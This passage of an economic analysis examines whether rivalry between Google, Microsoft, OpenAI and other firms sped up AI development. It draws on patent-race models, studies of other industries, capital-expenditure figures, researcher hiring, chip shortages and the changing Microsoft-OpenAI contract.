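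For a firm that is one step behind, the choice is less clear. Suppose the prize is $100 million, one step costs $5 million and two steps cost $15 million. The leader needs one more step to finish and its rival needs two. If the leader always took one step, the rival would try to catch up. If the leader always hurried and took two, the rival would give up and the leader would waste money. In the only stable outcome, both firms act unpredictably. The leader hurries 70% of the time, while the rival gives up 80% of the time and otherwise takes two steps. If the rival had needed three steps, it would have given up and the leader would have spent $5 million.

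Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the boat in front needs a way to stop the others from passing it rather than more sail. He also describes a 1985 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which a firm that has done less research than its rival can still be the effective leader if it values the prize more or can add to its research more cheaply. Google's profits and computing power could give it this kind of advantage over a start-up that has slightly better models.

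Other assumptions lead to the opposite prediction. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert also covers, a leader may rely on the knowledge it has built up and spend less, while the follower spends more to catch up. The result depends on how much each extra year of research improves a firm's chances, which nobody has measured well for AI.

AI companies may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead of each other, a possibility raised in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which was written when all three authors were at OpenAI. In that case, a firm that misses one generation of models can try again with the next, so falling far behind is less discouraging than in a race for a single patent. Askell and colleagues expected a small gap between companies to increase the pressure for speed. They also pointed out that being first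 is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and from customers' reactions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of a disaster that ends every firm's profits.

### Evidence from other industries

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found signs that competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, so an industry whose firms earned 5% of sales after capital costs scored 0.95. Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95 and then fell, forming an inverted U.

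Innovation can itself change competition, for example if a successful inventor drives its rivals out. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at changes in competition caused by government policies, including privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. They got the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

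Their explanation resembles the race models. When two firms are level, competition reduces the profit from staying level more than the profit from getting ahead, so both innovate to escape it. A firm that is behind already earns little, and competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up. Industries with weak competition tend to have more firms that are level, so extra competition speeds them up. Where competition is already intense, more industries have a clear leader and discouraged followers. Griffith and Van Reenen's later review, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, also gave the inverted U a central place.

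In 2022 Alphabet's operating profit was about 26% of its revenue, and Microsoft's was about 42% in the year to that June. On a simple reading, these margins put both companies far to the left of the curve's peak, where more competition goes with more innovation. But the curve describes average margins in British industries such as cars, steel and textiles, and is probably a poor guide to two companies as unusual as these. Still, the simple reading fits Gilbert's view of the wider evidence. He found little support for the idea that monopolies are better at developing new products, and some support for the idea that competition helps.

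None of this shows that one company reacts to another's moves. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested directly for such reactions in the pharmaceutical industry, which many people considered a perfect example of racing. Ten large drug companies supplied internal data on individual research programmes over more than 17 years, covering the search for promising drugs but not clinical testing. Four pharmaceutical companies helped pay for the study. If the companies had been racing, one firm's increase in spending on a type of drug should have led others to spend more on it too.

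Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between rivals' spending, and it disappeared once they accounted for how promising each field was. Sudden changes in one firm's spending were not correlated with changes at other firms either. A company's research became more productive when its rivals' research succeeded, presumably because it could learn from their results. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the companies were mostly responding to the same scientific and commercial opportunities. They added that their findings did not rule out strategic behavior, because theorists can explain almost any pattern of spending as the outcome of some race.

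Google and Microsoft may have spent more on AI in 2023 because both had learned that language models worked and that people wanted them, rather than because each was reacting to the other. ChatGPT makes the two explanations especially hard to separate because it was both a rival's product and the best evidence so far of what customers would use. If a university had released the same chatbot and then withdrawn it, Google might still have put more people on its own chatbot, but it would probably have felt less need to do so within 100 days.

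The disk-drive industry better supports the idea of a race. Josh Lerner studied how disk-drive makers competed between 1971 and 1988 to store more data in the same area, and found that firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites his study and two others as evidence that firms that are behind try to catch up, while firms defending a position have less incentive to innovate. Disk-drive makers could measure a rival's progress by examining its latest product, which may be one reason they behaved differently from drug companies still searching for a molecule. AI companies can test each other's models on the day they come out, so in this respect they are more like disk-drive makers.

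Spending more doesn't guarantee results, however. Among makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuits onto chips, established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements, as the theory predicts. But their research was much less productive than the newcomers' when they tried to use radical innovations. An alarmed incumbent may therefore speed up the field less than you would expect from its budget.

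### Six conditions for a response

The models and studies suggest that a company is likely to speed up when most of these conditions hold:

- Its managers can see the rival's move. A model that a laboratory trains in secret can't alarm anyone until news of it gets out.
- The move threatens profit that the company already earns. This is what separates the monopolist who gains nothing from innovating from the one who gains $60 million.
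- The company has cash, chips, experienced staff and preferably a model that is nearly ready. In American drug research between 1975 and 1999, firms with more cash before a patent race were more likely to win it.
- The gap looks closable. A firm that expects to stay behind may save its money.
- Being early pays, for example because users get into habits that are hard to change. If it is easy to copy the leader later, waiting costs little.
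- Haste looks cheap compared with waiting. A company may fear lawsuits, embarrassment or an expensive failure more than it fears the rival.

The conditions overlap, and some can make up for others. A company with enough cash can buy the chips it lacks, and a badly frightened one will accept more risk. These conditions are also a more reliable guide to faster product releases than to faster frontier development.

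### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It could write passable articles and simple computer code, and when given a few examples in its instructions, it could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. It impressed many researchers, but OpenAI at first offered it only to selected developers and kept a waiting list until November 2021. Altman wrote on Twitter in July 2020 that the hype was "way too much". Google did not release a competing chatbot to the public and, as far as outsiders know, did not declare an emergency.

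Google had invented the transformer, designed its own chips and already built a chatbot, Meena, so it had most of what it needed to respond. But GPT-3 posed no visible danger to search advertising that year. Few Google Search users had heard of it, and it produced false statements and lacked information about recent events. Launching a chatbot would also have risked the embarrassment Google's managers feared. Even Microsoft's purchase of an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying code that September did not set off a public contest over search.

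Google's laboratories responded to GPT-3 more strongly than the public reaction suggested. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 but did not describe it publicly until a year later. Gopher was larger than GPT-3, and DeepMind had previously been better known for game-playing systems. DeepMind may have been planning the model anyway, but the timing at least raises the possibility that GPT-3 sped up frontier development at Google without speeding up its products. Such a response is easy to miss in a history that relies on launches and leaked memos.

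### Microsoft in 2019 and Google in 2022

The threat that alarmed Kevin Scott in 2019 put a fairly modest share of Microsoft's profits at risk, since Bing was small and Azure's main competitor was Amazon. In the 1983 model, a company two steps behind drops out, but Microsoft could afford to pay a partner to help it catch up. The $1 billion it committed was about 2.5% of its $39 billion profit for the year, so it stood to lose little if it was wrong.

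Google met more of the conditions at the end of 2022 than it had in 2020. It had much the same advantages and better models, but now ChatGPT was famous, people were using it for questions they might have asked Google, and waiting looked at least as risky as launching. Because so many other things stayed the same, this comparison is the best evidence in the four cases that a visible threat to profits matters, although two more years of research had also made a good chatbot easier to build. Haste also cost more than it had seemed likely to, as the fall in Alphabet's shares that February showed.

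### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google was challenging OpenAI's lead in chatbots. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Mint reported that Gemini had 650 million users a month, compared with 800 million a week for ChatGPT. The real gap was larger, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the product every week. But Google had trained Gemini 3 on its own chips, which potentially gave it a large cost advantage over companies that bought theirs from Nvidia. Alphabet's shares reached a record high the next day, partly because investors thought Google might be catching up.

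In early December, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He wanted them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay other work, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

OpenAI can't have started GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, because it released the model 23 days later and a frontier model takes much longer than that to build. Its executives said that they had been working on it for many months and that the memo was not the reason for the release date. They had an interest in not seeming to rush, but the claim is plausible. In the emergency, OpenAI probably moved people and computing power from new products to ChatGPT, and it may have released the model a few days or weeks earlier than planned.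 It also delayed advertising, which was supposed to help pay for future models, although it began testing advertisements in early 2026.

OpenAI had no profits to protect, so the condition about threatened profits fits this case only loosely. But it had a lead in users and, according to Mint, about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments, which it could hardly meet unless revenue grew enormously. If customers and investors moved to Google, OpenAI would lose the profits it expected. A company can apparently react to a threat to expected profits much as Google reacted to a threat to existing ones.

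The case is also easier to interpret than Google's in 2022. By late 2025 OpenAI already knew that people wanted chatbots, so Gemini 3 mainly showed it how good Google's models had become. Rivalry is therefore a more likely explanation for OpenAI's alarm than a newly discovered opportunity.

### How well the conditions fit

The table sets the four cases side by side. Several of the entries are judgements that someone else could reasonably make differently.

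| Condition | Google after GPT-3, 2020 | Microsoft, 2019 | Google after ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI after Gemini 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers could see the move | Yes, but few customers could | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It threatened profit | Not visibly | Partly | Yes | Expected profit only |
| The company had the means | Yes | Cash, but not enough staff or infrastructure | Yes | Yes, with investors' money |
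| The gap looked closable | Yes | With a partner | Yes | Yes |
| Being early paid | Unclear | Probably | Probably, though Google was already late | Probably |
| Haste looked cheap compared with waiting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response | No public chatbot, but a larger model in private | $1 billion for OpenAI, within six weeks of Scott's email | Public chatbot in 16 weeks | Other projects delayed, new model in 23 days |

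The conditions fit reasonably well, but a list fitted to four cases proves little. Six conditions that can each be true or false allow 64 combinations, and the table contains four of them. Only one case is a muted response, and even that one looks less muted after Gopher. The three alarms are in the table partly because they became famous, while a company that notices a rival's progress and doesn't react rarely makes the news. Knowing how a case ended also makes it easier to believe that the conditions for that ending were present.

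A fairer test of the list is a company that was not used to draw it up, such as Apple. Apple had as much cash as almost anyone and could see ChatGPT as clearly as Google could. But people used ChatGPT on their iPhones, so it did not threaten Apple's main profits. Apple did not join the race to build the most capable models, and in January 2026 it announced that it would base its own models on Google's Gemini. This fits the list, although Apple may also have tried harder than it admitted and failed.

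Meta fits less well. Chatbots had not visibly hurt advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's revenue was growing quickly. Yet in June 2025 it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta's managers may have feared a threat that was still years away, or they may have wanted a share of a new market. In the second case, they were behaving like Arrow's outsider, who has a reason to hurry even without a threat.

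## Whether money, chips and researchers followed

Other companies besides Meta also spent heavily on AI without an obvious threat to their profits. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together planned about $730 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. This is spending on long-lasting assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. If competition between Microsoft and Google caused much of this spending, their budgets should have grown soon after ChatGPT's release, and faster than those of Amazon and Meta, which don't run general search engines.

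### Capital expenditure since 2021

The figures are in billions of dollars. Those for 2026 are forecasts, except Microsoft's for the year to June.

| Year | Alphabet | Microsoft, year to June | Microsoft, calendar year | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 23.2 | 55.4 | 19.2 |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 48.1 | 28.1 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 44.5 | 55.6 | 77.7 | 39.2 |
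| 2025 | 91.4 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 128.3 | 72.2 |
| 2026 | 195–205 | 115.9 | about 170* | about 220 | 135–145 |
| July–September 2026 | 51.4 | – | 45.2* | 75.9 | 34.9 |

*Includes finance leases. The other Microsoft figures do not.

The numbers come from the companies' accounts and forecasts. TickerLeague, a site that collects such accounts, lists the Alphabet series up to 2025, and Microsoft (2026) gives the last three fiscal years, which end in June, in its annual filing. Microsoft's fiscal year to June 2023 includes only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the calendar-year column, which sums its quarterly payments, is the fairer comparison.

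Microsoft's spending is also the hardest of the four to measure. The $115.9 billion is the cash it paid for property and equipment, but the figure it gives investors usually includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. With those leases included, it spent more than $145 billion in the same year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

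In July 2026 Microsoft decided to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. More of its future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of the total. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told investors on a call that month that this change moved the forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion and that her expectations were otherwise the same (Microsoft, 2026). By October the forecast was about $170 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai.

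### Google's money came a year late

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by only 2% in 2023. In the first half of that year, just after the "code red", it was about a fifth lower than a year earlier, partly because Alphabet had bought office buildings in New York and London in early 2022. In January 2023 the company announced 12,000 job cuts. It wasn't short of cash, since it spent $61.5 billion that year buying back shares. Capital expenditure began to climb in the last three months of 2023, when it was 45% higher than a year earlier, and it rose by 63% in 2024.

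Microsoft's spending began to climb sooner than Google's, in the spring of 2023, and finished the calendar year 42% higher, an increase of about $10 billion. Oliver Habryka had expected much of the extra money to come from Google's budgets, but in 2023 far more came from Microsoft.

A year's delay is consistent with a response to ChatGPT, because a large data centre can take two years to build, and in 2023 hardly anyone could buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted. But the delay also gave managers time to see whether customers would pay for AI, and they may have acted more on sales than on fear.

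Google also didn't need much new money to train a better model. Stanford University's AI Index, using estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, put the computing cost of training Gemini Ultra at $191 million in cloud rental prices, about 0.6% of Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2023. The estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, which probably cost several times as much. Even so, Google could take enough chips from other projects, so its first response would barely show up in its accounts.

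### Amazon and Meta spent more too

In 2023 Amazon's capital expenditure fell by 17% and Meta's by 12%, which makes Microsoft's increase stand out. Neither company is a perfect comparison, because Amazon was cutting back after building too many warehouses during the pandemic and Meta was reducing costs after a bad 2022.

Alphabet and Microsoft's combined spending grew 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2025, and so did Amazon and Meta's. If competition over search had been the main reason for the boom, spending should have grown faster at Alphabet and Microsoft.

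This is a good argument against giving search much of the credit after 2023, but a much weaker one against crediting rivalry in general. Amazon runs the largest cloud business, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave customers a reason to leave it for Azure. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of Amazon's October 2026 investor call, reports that chief executive Andy Jassy said the company had to invest to stay in the lead. If Amazon was partly reacting to Microsoft, using it as a comparison understates the effect of Microsoft's moves.

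Like the drug companies that Cockburn and Henderson studied, all four may also have been responding to the same opportunity.

### The risk of spending too little

On a call with investors in July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai how long Google could keep investing at this level. He answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He argued that Google could use any excess equipment elsewhere in its business. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that he would rather build capacity too early than too late.

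The managers' reasoning in these remarks resembles the pre-emption incentive, because they feared losing a position they already held or expected to hold. They were also justifying heavy spending to the investors whose money it was. Zuckerberg reasoned much as Pichai did, so the argument doesn't depend on owning a search engine.

Alphabet and Microsoft both spent more in 2025 than they had forecast. Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion, according to its *2024 annual report*, and spent $91 billion. Microsoft predicted $30 billion for July to September and spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the same three months of 2026, less than its forecast of more than $50 billion. It is unclear whether Microsoft chose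 to spend less or its suppliers delivered late.

Investors pushed Google to do more about AI in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 many thought it was spending too much. Between July and September, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, $9.1 billion less than its capital expenditure. The shortfall partly reflected a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion by issuing shares, and its stock fell more than 10% in evening trading after the results came out, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash by $42.4 billion over twelve months, and Meta (2026) reported a shortfall of $2.1 billion for the latest quarter. Google can still outspend OpenAI for years, though it no longer pays for everything out of current earnings.

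Alphabet did not change its plans when its shares fell. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* quotes its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as still expecting capital expenditure "to increase significantly in 2027". Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of spending commitments in the company's latest filing, some running past 2031. These commitments may make it difficult for Alphabet to slow down even if its managers stop fearing competitors.

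### Researchers changed teams

In 2023 Google's response was easier to see in its organisation than in its budget. On 20 April Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into one unit, Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist. Pichai said that combining the researchers into one team backed by Google's computing resources would significantly accelerate progress, and that their first project would be a series of powerful models, which became Gemini.

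Google had been funding two separate efforts to build large language models. In late March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It recommended about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter. A week later Google Brain published PaLM, which was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Brain had presumably started training PaLM before it could use DeepMind's result, but a single team would have been more likely to learn of it in time.

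Google could have merged Google Brain and DeepMind years earlier, and DeepMind's founders had instead tried to win more independence. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release and freed people and chips for a frontier model, so it is fairly good evidence that Google was responding to OpenAI. It is harder to tell how much time the merger saved, because the first Gemini arrived within eight months but both laboratories already had strong models to build on.

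Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive jobs in 2019. In December 2022 Pichai brought them in to review the company's AI plans, the New York Times reported the following month. Brin then began working with the Gemini researchers several days a week. In February 2025 he told the team in a memo that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week. A founder with his authority can probably settle arguments about who gets the chips, though outsiders can't measure the effect.

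Both companies also paid start-ups for experienced researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, to run its consumer AI business. It also hired his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 people, and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Five months later, Google agreed to a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that brought back Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left the company because it wouldn't release their chatbot. Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders.

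Hiring of this kind moves skilled people between companies without increasing their number. Inflection's staff were already training large models before Microsoft hired them, so the move could speed up the frontier only if they achieved more at Microsoft, for example because they had more chips or better colleagues. There is little sign so far that they have. Two years after the hiring, Semafor described Microsoft as still playing catch-up in building its own models, and Suleyman said it had "the resources to make sure that we do catch up".

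Microsoft and Alphabet have increased their research budgets much more slowly than their capital spending. Between the financial years 2024 and 2026, Microsoft's research and development expenses rose 21%, from $29.5 billion to $35.6 billion, while its cash spending on property and equipment rose 161%. Alphabet spent $61 billion on research and development in 2025, by Mint's figures, about 54% more than in 2022, while its capital expenditure nearly tripled. The research budgets also cover work that has little to do with frontier models, from Windows to self-driving cars.

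### When there are not enough chips

If Nvidia can make only a million chips in a year and Microsoft orders an extra 100,000, other customers get 100,000 fewer. Microsoft can then develop AI faster, but those customers slow down, and Nvidia can charge more. The extra demand increases total supply only after Nvidia's suppliers build more factories. In 2023 the main bottleneck was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, said in September 2023 that the shortage would last about 18 months. Google designs its own AI chips, so it depended less on Nvidia, but it needed the same kind of packaging and memory.

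Three years later the companies were still short of capacity, and memory had become a serious problem. When Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Jassy mainly blamed memory chip prices, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Most of the extra $20 billion therefore paid for higher prices rather than more computing, so dollar figures exaggerate the growth in computing power.

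Jassy also said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is more than two million a year (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He said customers were using the capacity almost as fast as it arrived.

Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that demand for Azure still exceeded its capacity. According to its annual filing, others owed it $27.8 billion in connection with buying server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier, and it had set aside $11.3 billion under an agreement with a supplier. Microsoft doesn't explain these arrangements in detail, but it seems to be using its cash to secure scarce parts on a scale that smaller customers can't match.

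Electricity can be the limit even when there are enough chips. In November 2025 Satya Nadella said that Microsoft might have chips sitting in storage because it lacked finished buildings with the power to run them.

Microsoft briefly slowed its expansion in early 2025. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases, and in March that it had dropped plans for about 2 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. They thought this was mainly because Microsoft had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training. Microsoft said it might pace its building in some areas but would keep growing. Its quarterly cash spending rose only from $15.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $17.1 billion the following spring, then nearly doubled by the end of 2025.

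According to the same analysts, Google took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up abroad, and Meta took some in the United States. Microsoft's pause therefore let its rivals get data centres sooner, and it probably slowed the field much less than it slowed Microsoft.

### How much of the spending reaches the frontier

Chips used to serve customers don't directly make the next model more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Only a small part of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments.

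Google and Microsoft don't publish a similar breakdown, and their mix must be very different because they rent so much computing to others. Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. Those companies therefore paid Microsoft more than $21 billion, partly for computing they used to serve their own customers. Their share of Microsoft's AI chips was probably larger than their share of its cloud revenue, because that revenue includes much of the Office business.

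Epoch's researchers also estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the 2026 equivalent of a training run that cost $191 million in 2023 would cost about $2.6 billion, a little over 1% of what Alphabet plans to spend this year. Even if experiments cost ten times as much as the final run, most of Alphabet's spending would go elsewhere.

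The same chips can often do either job, however, so managers can give more of them to researchers. In October 2025 Nadella told investors that Microsoft sometimes turned down business because "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Sales of AI services also help pay for later models. The spending boom therefore made faster frontier development possible but did not guarantee it.

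### Progress sped up in 2024

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but closer to every four months from 2024.

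The speed-up came 16 months after ChatGPT's release, about the delay we might expect if the rivalry caused it. But the big spending increase of 2024 came too late to have started the speed-up. A company that pays for chips in January, installs them by the summer and trains a model on them for several months would release the model early the next year. Microsoft's extra spending in 2023 and Google's decision to merge its two laboratories could have helped in time.

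There is also a good technical explanation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Other laboratories soon trained similar models, and scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to o1, although it had far less money than Google or Microsoft. Competition may have sped up this work, but the method would have raised scores in a less competitive industry too.

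The date itself is only an estimate. Hardly any model beat GPT-4 for about a year after March 2023, and a flat period like that makes later progress look faster. OpenAI may have felt more pressure to release something better once Anthropic and Google had caught up in early 2024. If so, rivalry among the laboratories themselves did speed up progress.

Training runs had also been growing quickly before Google declared an emergency. Epoch estimated in May 2024 that the computing used to train notable models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Companies that wanted to stay on that trend would eventually have had to spend tens of billions of dollars a year, even without pressure from a rival in 2022.

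## Backing a laboratory or building one: how the firms' deals change the number of competitors

For most of the time since 2019, Microsoft has paid another company to build its frontier models, while Google has built its own. When a large company funds an independent laboratory, it gives an existing competitor more computing power, which can help that laboratory move faster. A large company that trains its own frontier models becomes an additional competitor, which may affect the other laboratories' decisions for years.

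A deal can also remove a competitor. In early March 2024, Inflection AI said its latest model came close to GPT-4. Later that month, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Inflection then gave up on frontier models and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft did not yet have a frontier model of its own, so for a while the deal left one fewer company trying to build them.

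A laboratory with a rich backer may not be fully independent. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in 2023 that anyone building AI at a meaningful scale would depend on resources that only a few firms have. OpenAI, for example, could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build data centres for it.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

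When it first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would become the company's preferred partner for selling new AI technology. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building a product was the most obvious way to get it but would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead. ChatGPT later made OpenAI a product company anyway, and OpenAI began competing with Microsoft for some of the same customers.

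The table shows how the main terms changed. The terms come from the companies' announcements, except for the limit on Microsoft's AGI work before October 2025, which comes from press reports. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model, usually for a fee.

| Subject | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | All on Azure | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Azure is the "primary" cloud |
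| Where OpenAI sells its models | Azure | API only on Azure | API only on Azure, some other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Revenue share | Not announced | Each pays the other | Continues until AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Can use the models in its products | Until 2030 | Models and products until 2032 | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
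| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly barred | Reportedly barred | Allowed | Allowed |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing first. In 2023, Microsoft was to power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services (Microsoft, 2023), and OpenAI said that it trained all its models on Azure (OpenAI, 2023). Two years later, Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own data centres, mainly for research and training. On the same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. If Microsoft had decided not to support some of OpenAI's extra training, as TD Cowen's analysts thought, the old terms would have slowed OpenAI down.

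Microsoft and OpenAI argued longest about AGI. Microsoft's rights originally did not cover it, and OpenAI's board could decide when OpenAI had built it, so Microsoft could have lost access to the best models if the board declared AGI early. In 2025 Microsoft was holding up OpenAI's planned restructuring because it wanted to remove the clause excluding AGI, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

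They settled the dispute that October. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would include models built after AGI. Microsoft supported the restructuring and ended up with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. The stake was worth about $135 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion.

Early in 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, and Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that none of the terms between them had changed. They changed the terms in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites The Information's report that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft feared this would break their contract. The new agreement let OpenAI sell through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With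 Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue Microsoft earned from reselling OpenAI's products.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI can't spend that money on training, but the payments will stop once their total reaches a cap. Each revision of the companies' deals since 2023 has made it easier for OpenAI to find computing or customers elsewhere, so the deals probably slow OpenAI down less than they used to.

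### Why Microsoft had no frontier model of its own

Neither company published the clause that limited Microsoft's research, but OpenAI's announcement that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI" implies that it previously couldn't. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the contract had also capped how much computing Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

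After October 2025, Microsoft still had to stay below a computing threshold if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached. OpenAI described the threshold as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time, so it probably did not hold Microsoft back at first.

The contract seems to have both sped up and slowed down the field. Microsoft's money made OpenAI a stronger competitor to Google, but the cap kept Microsoft from becoming a competitor too. It is hard to say how much the cap delayed Microsoft, because the company also lacked experienced researchers before it hired the Inflection team.

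Suleyman's own explanations don't settle this. In August 2025 Microsoft released a test version of MAI-1-preview, its first large language model built entirely in-house, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. Suleyman presented the smaller number as a sign of efficiency, and told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, that the model was "punching way above its weight". Ten weeks later, when Microsoft was free of the cap, he complained about how restrictive it had been. The model could have been efficient and the cap restrictive, since a company that can't use more computing has a good reason to become efficient.

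### Microsoft's claims to have caught up

Outsiders could test MAI-1-preview on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranked 13th for text, behind models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025). The ranking was respectable for a first attempt but well short of the frontier.

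In June 2026 Microsoft released seven more models, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft had caught up with the best models of a few months earlier. He relied on Microsoft's own tests, in which the company said MAI-Thinking-1 matched leading models on important programming benchmarks and people preferred it to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons.

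The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) put MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, based on Microsoft's published benchmark scores. DeepSeek had released that model six months earlier, when the best American models were already better. Suleyman's claim therefore seems a little overstated, though Microsoft had improved a great deal in under a year.

Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it did not use distillation from other companies' models, because a model that imitates another is tied to that model's design and adapts badly to new situations. If that is right, Microsoft was learning to build frontier models itself, not just reusing OpenAI's discoveries.

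In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman predicted that the computing used to train frontier models would grow a thousandfold in three years, or tenfold each year. Epoch AI measured growth of four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training compute would grow only about 60 to 125 times in three years.
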